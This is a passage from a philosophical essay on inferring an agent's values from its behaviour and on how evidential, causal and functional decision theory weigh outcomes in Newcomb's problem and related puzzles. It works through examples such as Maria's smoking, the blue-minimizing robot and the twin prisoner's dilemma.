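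This is decent evidence that behaviour alone doesn't show which actions are mistakes. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture, since people can disagree for centuries about a question with a short answer. Even if the conjecture is false, the fourth step still applies, and we can't use simplicity to determine whether Maria likes or dislikes smoking.

A more technical worry is that a hypothesis that is "almost as simple" as another may still be much less likely. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of 50 bits makes one hypothesis about a million billion times more likely than another. Even the few bits needed to add two minus signs could matter. But which of the two opposite accounts needs the extra bits may depend on whether the language has a shorter expression for "highest" or for "lowest", which has nothing to do with Maria.

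Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalizing slow programs may do little to exclude the pair in the second row. Its planner runs the whole policy once for every act it compares, but Armstrong and Mindermann show how to write the pair so that it runs almost as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three contrived pairs, but one can build others that meet this requirement by using the second row's recipe in some situations and the third row's in the rest.

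Yet people often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation and go beyond a preference for simple explanations. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few would be enough to infer a person's values from her behaviour. One might be that people who say they regret something usually do.

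### What behaviour reveals if we know the planner

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the field that tries to infer rewards from behaviour, usually avoid the problem by assuming a planner. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examine how much an observer with unlimited data can learn about the reward under this assumption. One planner they consider is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that the agent sometimes makes mistakes but makes worse ones less often. They prove that such an agent's policy determines its reward except for two kinds of change to the reward that leave the policy the same.

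The first is *potential shaping*. Suppose Maria can walk to work through a park, and she gets a reward of 1 for reaching the park and another 1 for going on to the office. We could instead give her 11 for reaching the park and −9 for leaving it for the office. If later rewards count in full, the total is 2 either way, so she has the same reason to take that route. Her choices therefore don't reveal whether she loves arriving at the park and hates leaving, or mildly likes both.

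The second change redistributes reward among the possible results of an act. Suppose pressing a button leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. A reward of 10 for red and 0 for blue averages 5, and so does a reward of 0 for red and 10 for blue, so both fit the same behaviour. But if someone alters the button so that it leads to the red room nine times in ten, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average under the new ones.

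We can learn even less about an agent's values from her choices if she never makes mistakes. Her choices then show us only which acts she ranks highest. If she sometimes makes mistakes, how often she makes them also shows us how much she prefers the better acts.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that, for a fixed environment and discount rate, an expert's behaviour determines her reward only up to potential shaping. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers players who respond to each other and sets the more modest goal of finding a reward that would lead a player to make nearly the same best responses. Even this can be impossible for an observer who sees only one fixed pair of policies.

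Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work together with a parallel literature in economics. They treat a policy as the result of a reward, a discount rate for future rewards and the agent's beliefs about what each act leads to. With two situations and two acts, the policy takes two numbers to describe, the probability of a given act in each situation. By their count, the reward, discount rate and beliefs take eleven. They also point out that setting the reward for each act to the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it always fits the behaviour perfectly. This resembles the second row of Maria's table, where she wants to do whatever she does.

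Researchers can make progress by adding outside information, such as what people want. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers only want to win the game and restricted the form their beliefs could take. These assumptions let the researchers infer how players thought the direction of a serve would affect their chances. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions researchers who estimated people's driving skill from the knowledge that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. In both cases, the researchers needed to know what people wanted before they could infer beliefs or abilities.

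Seeing an agent in more than one environment also helps. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments can determine an agent's reward up to a constant. Knowing the whole policy would therefore remove much of the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe. But this works only if we know the planner, because otherwise Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs fit the behaviour in every environment.

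### Trading beliefs against values

Even if we know what an agent wants and that it chooses well given its beliefs, we may not know what those beliefs are. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It wants as many good outcomes as possible, and it has correctly learned that the first treatment works for 40% of its usual patients and the second for 60%.

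The AI then meets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. According to one model of the disease, the first treatment would work for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. According to another, the figures are 80% and 40%. Both models make identical predictions about the usual patients, so the AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it uses or which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also derive conditions under which an observer can rule out some of an agent's choices.

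We could settle this case by finding out what the AI would do with the new patients, which is part of its policy. In other cases, even the full policy doesn't determine an agent's beliefs and values, because of the mixing that *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* describes.

A farmer has to choose between wheat and barley. She thinks a dry summer has a probability of 0.6, and her utilities are these:

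| | Dry summer | Wet summer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 10 | 2 | (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 2) = 6.8 |
| Barley | 5 | 8 | (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 8) = 6.2 |

Now choose any positive factor for each state, such as 3 for a dry summer and 1 for a wet one. Divide the probability of each state by its factor, which gives 0.2 and 0.4, and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives 1/3 and 2/3. Then multiply the utilities in each state by the same factor:

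| | Dry summer | Wet summer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 30 | 2 | (1/3 × 30) + (2/3 × 2) ≈ 11.3 |
| Barley | 15 | 8 | (1/3 × 15) + (2/3 × 8) ≈ 10.3 |

Each state's probability times its utility changes by the same factor, here 5/3, and so does the expected utility of every act. The ranking therefore stays the same however many crops we add. The two farmers always plant the same crops, even though the first thinks a dry summer is likely and the second thinks it unlikely but cares three times as much about what happens if it comes.

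An observer cannot tell the two farmers apart by watching how their choices change as they learn about the weather. Suppose they both hear a forecast that is twice as likely before a dry summer as before a wet one. The first farmer's credence in a dry summer rises to 0.75, and the second's rises from 1/3 to 0.5. The expected utilities of wheat and barley are now 8 and 5.75 for the first farmer, and 16 and 11.5 for the second. The second farmer's numbers are exactly double, so both still plant wheat. They would also make the same choice after any other evidence about the weather, because it would multiply both farmers' odds by the same amount.

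Asking the farmers how likely a dry summer is wouldn't tell them apart, because if they have the same policy in every respect, they also give the same answer. If both say 60%, the second farmer is misreporting her credence. We can reasonably assume that people don't usually do this, just as Savage can reasonably assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Either assumption would rule out the second farmer, but neither follows from what she does.

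### If values are the policy

Someone who identifies values with the policy can accept all these results and call them harmless. On this view, every row of Maria's table describes the same values in different notation, and there is nothing left to infer. A commenter on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* similarly says that how we represent beliefs and values is all interpretation, because it changes nothing in the agent's behaviour.

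A drawback of treating a person's values as her policy is that she can never act against them. Suppose Maria smokes at parties but asks her doctor to help her stop. Her doctor will probably take the request as better evidence of what she wants than the smoking. But if her values are her policy, the request and the smoking are both just parts of it, and there is no further fact about which of them expresses what she wants. Her friends must also be wrong if they say she gives in to company, because giving in means acting against her values.

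If Maria's values are instead the reward in one of the pairs, her policy doesn't determine them. Two people with the same policy could have opposite values, one following the first row and the other its reverse. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that values are the policy, but it doesn't refute any of the three claims about algorithms. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't require pairs with the same policy to have the same algorithm. A defender of the identity claim can say that an algorithm has more structure than a policy. A program that compares rewards works differently from one that looks up acts in a fixed list, so if we could see how Maria reaches her decisions, we might discover which row is true.

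### Looking inside the algorithm

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that supports this reply. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, a full house of kings and tens. Only one hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. She has to call or fold, and she calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his behaviour that he will.

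They write an algorithm for each possibility. One estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 0.5. Both algorithms call in this situation, but if we could read the one Alice uses, we would know what she wants.

As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the number in the second algorithm is the chance that *Bob* will win. Alice then calls when she expects to beat him, so she wants the money after all and is judging her chances by his manner. The steps are the same under both readings, so to find out which is right we would have to check what the number tracks, for example whether it goes up when Bob has a good hand.

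Looking inside an agent rules out some rival accounts. A chess engine could score positions by how *bad* they are and choose the move with the lowest score. The way the program uses these scores makes them penalties, so we wouldn't say that the engine wants bad positions and always fails to get them. Similarly, an agent who always picks the lowest number is the same as one who always picks the highest with the signs reversed, so the second and last rows of Maria's table don't describe opposite desires. This doesn't help with the first row and its reverse, where the planner sometimes picks the highest number and sometimes the lowest. We can't tell from how Maria uses the numbers which of her choices are the mistakes.

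### The blue-minimizing robot

Some algorithms don't seem to contain anything we could call a want. Scott Alexander describes one in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, in which a robot moves forward, sweeps its camera across the scene and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. Anyone watching it would say it wants to get rid of blue objects.

But if we put the robot in a room with a grey projector that produces a blue hologram, it fires at the hologram again and again and ignores the projector. If we fit its camera with a lens that inverts colours, it doesn't resist, and from then on it shoots yellow objects. If we add a module with human-level intelligence but no control over the laser, the robot will carry on as before, even if the module understands holograms perfectly and is horrified by what the robot is doing.

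We could describe the robot as a blue-minimizer with a poor planner, or as a perfectly rational agent rewarded for shooting at whatever its camera registers as blue. Alexander rejects both descriptions and calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". He thinks adding exceptions to the robot's supposed goal until it fits the behaviour is like overfitting a curve, and that only the people who built the robot had the goal.

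In the comments, Wei Dai imagines another robot that behaves the same way but does have a utility function. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. We can read its utility function, but the world isn't a grid of coloured cells, so Dai asks what the robot actually wants. One commenter replies that it wants to take whatever action minimizes the number of blue cells in its current model, and that this probably doesn't correspond to any coherent utility function over the real world. So even if we can read an agent's utility function, we may not learn from it what the agent values outside its own model.

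Another commenter thinks humans are different because we can ask them what they want. They can reflect on the question and say they would defer to a wiser version of themselves. A third commenter imagines a robot that gives the same answers, with apparent humility, and then goes back to shooting blue things. This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on what people say. The obvious reply is that people's reflections sometimes change what they do, whereas this robot's never would. But we would still have to decide how much weight to give reflection when it conflicts with the rest of a person's behaviour.

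In his note *An algorithm with preferences*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes what an agent does (its output), what it is (its algorithm) and what it wants. He says that what it wants is an *interpretation* of what it does, and possibly also of what it is. People often miss this because they start with an algorithm that has a slot for the agent's goal, which already includes the interpretation. If the algorithm has no such slot, they have to rewrite it as a procedure applied to a goal, and there may be many ways to do so.

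A driver types a destination into a satnav, and the program finds a route. The program has a slot for the destination, and it is natural to call whatever fills that slot the goal. Now suppose an engineer builds a version that only gives directions to Leeds, with the destination mixed into the rest of the program. We could rewrite this version as a route-finder applied to "Leeds", or as a procedure for reaching Leeds applied to a road map or to a rule about avoiding tolls. Each rewriting computes the same directions, and in each the slot contains something that affects the route. Calling the destination the goal and the map a belief is sensible, but the existence of a slot isn't enough to justify it.

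So we can learn more about what an agent wants from its algorithm than from its policy, though how much more varies from agent to agent. The defender of the identity claim could stop looking for a goal inside the algorithm and say that the robot's values are its whole program. She and Alexander would then agree about how the robot works and disagree only about whether to call the program its values. It is hard to see what she gains by calling it that. On her view, the robot doesn't fail at anything when it fires at the hologram. Her view also implies that, if algorithms count as the same only when they work in the same way, the robot has different values from Dai's robot even if the two would always shoot at the same things.

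The determination claim is easier to defend. If what an agent wants is an interpretation of its algorithm, anyone who applies the same assumptions to two copies of the algorithm will reach the same verdict about both, unless the interpretation also uses facts about the agent's surroundings, as ours had to for Alice's estimate of her chances. Suppose two robots run Alexander's program, and only one has the inverting lens. One shoots blue objects and the other shoots yellow ones. If the robots want anything, and their wants concern objects in the world, they want different things even though their algorithm is the same. If their wants concern only their camera signals, they want the same thing.

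## Decision theories as different ways of fixing what depends on a choice

The story of Newcomb's problem stipulates that the one-boxer and the two-boxer both want only money. We can check whether this is possible by comparing their algorithms step by step. The agents can have the same utilities, agree about the predictor's record and do nearly the same arithmetic. They differ only in how they count the chance that the opaque box is full.

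### One sum with three sets of weights

The philosopher David Lewis set out such calculations in terms of *dependency hypotheses*, each a complete account of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Newcomb's problem has two, one on which the opaque box is full and one on which it is empty. The agent doesn't know which is true, and her choice won't affect which one is.

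To score an act *a*, take each dependency hypothesis *k*, multiply the utility of doing *a* under that hypothesis by a weight, and add up the results:

Score of *a* = Σ weight(*k*, *a*) × u(*a*, *k*)

In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer (2019) writes evidential and causal decision theory in this form. With some care, we can do the same for Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory.

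| Theory | Weight on *k* when scoring *a* |
|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory (EDT) | Her credence in *k* given that she does *a* |
| Causal decision theory (CDT) | Her credence in *k*, the same for every act |
| Functional decision theory (FDT) | Her credence in *k*, supposing that her decision function outputs *a* |

EDT and CDT correspond to two ways of supposing something. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz illustrates them with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to everything else we believe, we conclude that something stopped Hitler from using them, because we know he didn't use any. If we instead ask what would have happened had Germany built them, we conclude that he probably would have used them. EDT applies the first kind of supposition to the agent's act, and CDT applies the second.

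Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. On EDT, the scores are:

One box: (0.99 × 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 0) = 990,000

Both boxes: (0.01 × 1,001,000) + (0.99 × 1,000) = 11,000

On CDT, let *p* be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full:

One box: *p* × 1,000,000

Both boxes: (*p* × 1,001,000) + ((1 − *p*) × 1,000) = (*p* × 1,000,000) + 1,000

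Because *p* is the same in both lines, taking both boxes is better by 1,000 no matter how likely she thinks it is that the box is full. But on EDT, one-boxing is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

FDT gives the same numbers as EDT here, for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares say the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function. If we suppose the function outputs "one box", we must also suppose the model almost certainly gave that output yesterday, so the box is probably full.

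A problem about smoking separates FDT from EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance of getting it. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000. If her credence that she has the lesion is 0.9 if she smokes and 0.1 if she doesn't, her chance of avoiding cancer is 0.108 if she smokes and 0.892 if she doesn't. On EDT, smoking scores 109,000 and abstaining scores 892,000, so she should abstain. On CDT and FDT, smoking is better by 1,000, because the lesion neither responds to her act nor contains a model of her decision function.

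Defenders of EDT often reply that the lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, which the agent can notice. Once she has taken the desire into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about her health, so on EDT she should smoke. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a version of EDT that uses this defence also recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

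The formula needs a correction to cover every case for FDT. As Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, if the agent's decision function had a different output, she might never face the choice. The utility of doing *a* under *k* is then the wrong number to use. We can instead list the possible outcomes and weight the utility of each by its probability on the supposition that the function outputs *a*. The correction makes no difference in Newcomb's problem.

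### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and the agent's winnings are as follows:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. On CDT, the agent should defect, because whatever her twin does, she gets $1,000 more by defecting. The twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. If the agent is certain that they will choose alike, cooperating scores 1,000,000 on EDT and defecting scores 1,000. On FDT, she should also cooperate, because one decision function determines both choices.

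In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the agent cooperates because she herself would be better off if this course of reasoning ended in cooperation, not because she cares about her twin.

Cooperating can be rational even when the other player is not an exact twin. In Schwarz's example, two prisoners each serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Suppose a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. On EDT, confessing scores (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 0) = −4 and silence scores (0.8 × −1) + (0.2 × −8) = −2.4, so she should stay silent. On FDT, the 80% counts if it comes from the prisoners working through the same reasoning, but not if it reflects a mere statistical link, like the one between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem.

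### Three places to change a causal diagram

Anna Salamon (2009) argues in *Decision theory* that even a full account of what causes what would leave at least three possibilities for which weights are correct. She uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For example, the season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people go to the beach. To find out how many people would have gone if last Wednesday had been sunny, we set the weather to "sunny", ignore the arrow from the season, keep the day as Wednesday, and work out the resulting number of people at the beach.

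An agent can do the same with her own choice, but first she has to decide what to change. Salamon describes three options:

- She can change her *act* and ignore whatever caused it. The prediction stays the same, so she takes both boxes. Salamon identifies this with CDT.
- She can change her *innards*, the physical circuitry between her senses and her acts. The predictor scanned them, so the prediction changes too, and she takes one box.
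- She can change the *output of the computation* that she and the predictor's model both carry out. The prediction again changes, and she takes one box.

The last two give different answers in a prisoner's dilemma with a distant agent that runs the same algorithm but has never examined her. If she considers changing her circuitry, she defects, because the change would have no effect on that agent. She cooperates if she considers changing the output of the shared computation, since that would change both choices.

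What an agent should do still depends on the causal facts. A commenter on Salamon's essay imagines a predictor that only checks whether people have a red or a blue dot on their forehead. Everyone with a red dot has had a mental fault that makes them answer "one box" to everything, and everyone with a blue dot has taken both boxes. The prediction is as accurate as before, but the dot doesn't depend on the agent's act, circuitry or computation, so she should take both boxes under all three methods. But two agents can agree about every causal arrow in both cases and still disagree about which part of the diagram to change.

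### Holding fixed the past or the laws

CDT evaluates each act only by what it would cause. This makes it look like the most straightforward of the three theories, but it is hard to say what an act would cause in a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together settle everything that happens.

Suppose Anna walks to work in such a world, and we ask what would have happened if she had taken the bus. With the same laws and the same initial conditions, she would have walked. So in any world where she takes the bus, either the past was different or something broke one of our laws. Lewis argued that history would have been the same until shortly before her choice, when a small "miracle" would have broken one of our laws. The philosopher Cian Dorr argues that our laws would have held and the past would have been slightly different all the way back.

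Both answers have odd consequences. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara repeats Dorr's example of Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. On Lewis's account, if someone had given Frank a glass of water during a debate, the law would have had an exception, and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake.

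The odd consequences spread to CDT. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, adapts two problems from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In the first, a gambler is certain that the world is deterministic and that miracles never happen. She must take one of these bets:

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

She should obviously take bet A. But suppose Lewis is right. If she takes A, she wins $10, but if she had taken B, there would have been a miracle and she would have won $11. If she takes B, she wins $1, and if she had taken A, there would have been a miracle and she would have won nothing. Either way, B does better than A, so according to CDT she should take B. Dorr's account leads to the same bad advice if we replace "no miracle" with a description of the universe's actual initial conditions.

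Gallow wants to say that if she had chosen differently, the past would have been the same *and* no law would have been broken. CDT then favours bet A in both problems. But he must then reject a plausible principle of reasoning. On the usual view, if two things would have been true, anything that follows from them together would also have been true. Here, it follows from the same past and unbroken laws that she would have chosen exactly as she did.

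In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) keep Lewis's framework but ignore some of its results. In their example, Simone is 99% sure of a claim about the past and is offered a bet on it. She wins a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that if the claim is true, it and the laws of nature together guarantee that she will turn the bet down. On ordinary CDT, she should bet, because betting scores (0.99 × 10,000) − (0.01 × 10) = 9,899.90. But the laws allow her to bet only if the claim is false, in which case she loses.

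Sandgren and Williamson tell her to cross out any outcome that she knows would require a broken law, then spread her credence over the outcomes that remain for that act. Betting now scores −10 and declining scores 0, so she declines. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know that any particular outcome would require a broken law, so she crosses nothing out and still takes both boxes.

McNamara thinks the trouble comes from ignoring context. Suppose you decline a bet on heads while a coin is in the air, and it lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had accepted. Here we hold fixed the result of the toss, which came after your choice, so we sometimes hold fixed more than the past. On McNamara's account, the context makes some question salient, such as how the coin landed, and we hold its answer fixed. In Frank's debate, the salient question is whether his law is true,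 so giving him a glass of water would not have refuted him. Sometimes the context allows more than one reading, and then it can be indeterminate what would have happened.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, a LessWrong essay, goes further and treats such questions as being about what we know. The essay describes two people who will both choose option A. If we tell the first that the other will choose A, she will see his choice as independent of hers, but if we tell her, just as truthfully, that he will choose the same as she does, she will see his choice as depending on hers.

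Philosophers in these debates can agree about the laws, the past and the payoffs and still disagree about what to hold fixed. Ordinary English doesn't settle the question, because it lets us hold different things fixed in different conversations. In practice, these philosophers start with a judgement about which bet is sensible and look for an account of "would have" that supports it. They don't always agree about the bets either. McNamara quotes Adam Elga's view that the case for taking both of Newcomb's boxes applies equally to the seemingly foolish bet on the past, so people who accept the first have reason to accept the second. There may be a fact that settles what to hold fixed, but nobody has found one that an agent could check without already having a view about how to choose.

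The same question is harder for FDT, which requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function had an output that it doesn't have. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they derive contradictions from it. By that standard, anything would follow from supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing, including that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as an open problem. The essay on logical counterfactuals suggests imagining a different but similar function that does have the other output, and substituting it wherever the original appears, but leaves open what "similar" should mean.

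### Can different values explain the different choices?

If no fact about the world determines the weights, they might come from the agent, as her utilities do, and so be part of what she values. We can test this by trying to make an EDT agent always choose like a CDT agent who wants money, changing only what the EDT agent wants.

We can first try making the EDT agent give no weight to the contents of the opaque box. For her, taking one box is worth 0 and taking both is worth 1,000, so she takes both. We can't tell her apart from the CDT agent at the moment of choice.

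But suppose that, before the predictor makes its forecast, someone offers to bind each agent to taking only the opaque box. The CDT agent knows that she will take both boxes if she stays free and that the predictor will probably foresee this, so she expects $11,000. If she accepts, the predictor will probably foresee that she will take only the opaque box, so she expects $990,000. Accepting would *cause* the predictor to fill the box, so she would pay up to $979,000 for the offer. Yudkowsky and Soares say she would "leap" at the opportunity. (She would refuse a similar offer to stop her smoking in the lesion problem, since it wouldn't lower her chance of cancer.) The EDT agent would pay nothing, because the arrangement would only lose her the $1,000 she cares about.

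Both agents take both boxes, but only the CDT agent wants the million. She ends up with less money than a one-boxer because of how she reasons about her choice, not because she is indifferent to the million.

No other way of valuing sums of money would make an EDT agent choose as the CDT agent does in every case. Suppose a machine replaces the predictor and fills the opaque box *after* the agent chooses. It puts in a million with probability 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. The CDT agent now takes one box, because her choice affects what is in the opaque box. But given either act, each sum is exactly as likely with the machine as with the predictor. An EDT agent who cares only about how much money she ends up with must therefore give each act the same score in both cases, so she can't follow the CDT agent in taking both boxes from the predictor and one from the machine.

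So the EDT agent can match the CDT agent only if her utilities depend on what her acts cause. Suppose she values only how much more she gets than she would have got by taking just the opaque box. With the predictor, taking both boxes always adds $1,000, so she takes both. With the machine, taking both probably costs her nearly a million, so she takes only the opaque box. She would also pay to bind herself, if we compare binding herself with staying free in the same way.

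Even this doesn't work everywhere. In what Spencer calls "The Frustrater", an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, which contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor foresaw that she would take one box, it put all $100 in the other. If it foresaw that she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. According to CDT, she should never take the envelope, because the expected amounts in the boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. An EDT agent who values only what her act adds to the $40 expects to lose nearly $40 by taking either box, so she takes the envelope.

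We can guarantee a match by multiplying each utility by the CDT weight and dividing it by the EDT weight (as long as the EDT weight isn't zero). The EDT calculation then gives the CDT score. In Newcomb's problem, if the CDT agent has a credence of 0.5 that the box is full, the new utilities for a full box are:

One box: 1,000,000 × 0.5 / 0.99 ≈ 505,000

Both boxes: 1,001,000 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 50,050,000

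This EDT agent supposedly values $1,001,000 about 99 times as much as $1,000,000. If the CDT agent's credence fell to 0.1, both values would fall to a fifth of their previous size. So the EDT agent's supposed values would change, as credences do, whenever the CDT agent learned something about the box.

It is no easier to turn a CDT agent into an FDT agent by changing what she wants. Schwarz notes that a CDT agent who cares as much about her clone's prison sentence as about her own will stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma with her clone, just as a selfish FDT agent would. But if we replace the clone with a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with theirs, the selfish FDT agent confesses, while a CDT agent who cares as much about strangers as about clones still stays silent. Schwarz also points out that the caring CDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since no one else's welfare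 is at stake.

### When redescription becomes trivial

Moral philosophers similarly debate whether they can "consequentialize" any moral theory, that is, restate it as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. Suppose a theory forbids Anna to break a promise even to prevent two other people from breaking theirs. That seems to conflict with aiming for the best outcome, since two broken promises are worse than one. But we can say that, from Anna's point of view, an outcome in which *she* breaks a promise is worse than one in which two other people do. Following the theory then means bringing about the outcome that is best from her point of view.

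James Dreier argued that this method works for moral theories generally if the ranking of outcomes can vary from person to person. Douglas Portmore defends it as a way to keep common moral judgements while accepting that an agent may always do what has the best results, as ranked from the agent's position. Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) replied that the method does not work for some theories. Brown requires a single ranking for everyone, which already excludes the theory about Anna's promise. He also points to theories on which an agent sometimes can't avoid doing wrong. No ranking can reproduce these, because in any finite set of options at least one is at least as good as every other.

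So whether the method succeeds depends on what we allow into the ranking. If we allow everything, it always succeeds, so its success is uninformative. We could give each act a utility of 1 if the agent performs it and 0 if she doesn't, which is how we made Maria perfectly rational whether or not she smoked. A redescription is informative only if some choices would contradict it. We therefore have to settle the utilities before looking at the choice they are supposed to explain, and not change them just because the agent's credences or options change.

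By this test, the utilities of 505,000 and 50,050,000 are trivial, but an EDT agent's desire for her acts to add money is not, because there are choices she wouldn't make. Some people have desires like this. A runner may want to win by running faster, and get little pleasure from a win that came because her rivals fell ill.

But such an agent differs from a CDT agent who wants money, even when they make the same choices. After each has taken both boxes, but before looking inside, the CDT agent hopes the opaque box is full. The agent who wants only to add money has added her $1,000 and doesn't care whether the opaque box holds a million. Someone who thinks only choices matter can dismiss this difference, but the story stipulates that the two-boxer wants as much money as possible, and only the CDT agent fits that description.

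Some patterns of choice don't fit any utilities unless we let utilities vary with the options. In another of Spencer's cases, an agent points to a white or a black box and receives what is inside. One box contains $100 and the other is empty, and she gets an extra $5 for pointing with her right hand. A predictor has tried to put the money in the box she won't choose, but it foresees right-handed choices 90% of the time and left-handed ones only 50% of the time. She can therefore expect $50 if she points with her left hand and $15, including the bonus, if she points with her right.

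Spencer thinks she may reasonably point to the white box with her left hand, although using her right would win her $5 more wherever the money is. But if she can no longer choose the black box, he thinks she must use her right hand, since that is better than her only alternative whatever the white box contains. So using her left hand to point to the white box is acceptable when she has four options but irrational when she has two. No score that ignores the other options can give both verdicts. We would have to make the value of using her left hand depend on what else she could do, as the economist did with Erna and the last apple.

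### Rationality, metaphysics or no single standard

Most philosophers who write about Newcomb's problem accept that the one-boxer and the two-boxer both want money, and argue about which of them is pursuing it rationally. In Schwarz's presentation, one-boxers point out that previous participants who took one box nearly always got a million, while most who took both got a thousand. Two-boxers reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. They think the one-boxers had better options and left some of the money behind.

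Two-boxers also ask us to imagine a friend who can see inside the opaque box. Whether it is full or empty, she would advise taking both boxes, and it seems odd to reject advice that we know a better-informed friend would give. EDT even implies that an agent should pay to avoid learning what is in the box, although learning this can't change the contents. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and will reveal the contents unless the agent pays £100,000. If the agent sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are, which would be strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so she expects only £51,000. If she pays and takes only the opaque box without looking, she expects £950,000 minus the £100,000 payment, or £850,000.

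Yudkowsky and Soares reject the claim that Newcomb's predictor merely rewards irrational people. They argue that the predictor responds only to what it expects an agent to do, however she decides, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. They contrast this with a world that rewards agents for choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, where the reward would still be no reason to choose alphabetically. Schwarz replies that which agents do better depends on their surroundings, what they care about and how we measure success. An agent who can already see a million in front of her gets more by taking both boxes. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

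If this is a dispute about rationality, at least one side is making a mistake, and an agent must be able to make that mistake without changing what it wants. That counts against the correspondence claim. So does the CDT agent's offer of 979,000, because people don't pay that much for something they don't value.

In recent forum discussions, some other writers see a metaphysical disagreement, arguing that FDT makes sense only if an agent is, in some sense, the computation her body carries out. If she is, then when her twin or the predictor's model produces an answer, she is producing it too, so it is natural for her to treat the answer as hers to decide. If she is just one particular body, it is less clear why she should. On this view, FDT's defenders and critics argue about who gets more money because they haven't noticed that they disagree about what an agent is.

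People who resist this diagnosis say that a model used for choosing needn't be a claim about reality. A poker player might roll a die to decide whether to bluff, and fold on certain rolls, without believing anything strange about herself. The first group answers that poker players usually play many hands, so being hard to predict has ordinary causal benefits. Someone who thinks she is a body rather than a computation can also cooperate with an exact copy, since EDT still recommends it. Some commenters on Salamon's essay distrust the whole idea of a shared computation. One compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Another says that we can compare the processes in two heads directly, just as two plants can be similar without being copies of an ideal plant.

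If the disagreement is metaphysical, it is about what is true, so it is more like a difference in credences than a difference in desires. The defender of the correspondence claim could still call it a difference in values, but only in the broad sense that the gamblers who disagreed about a coin had different values.

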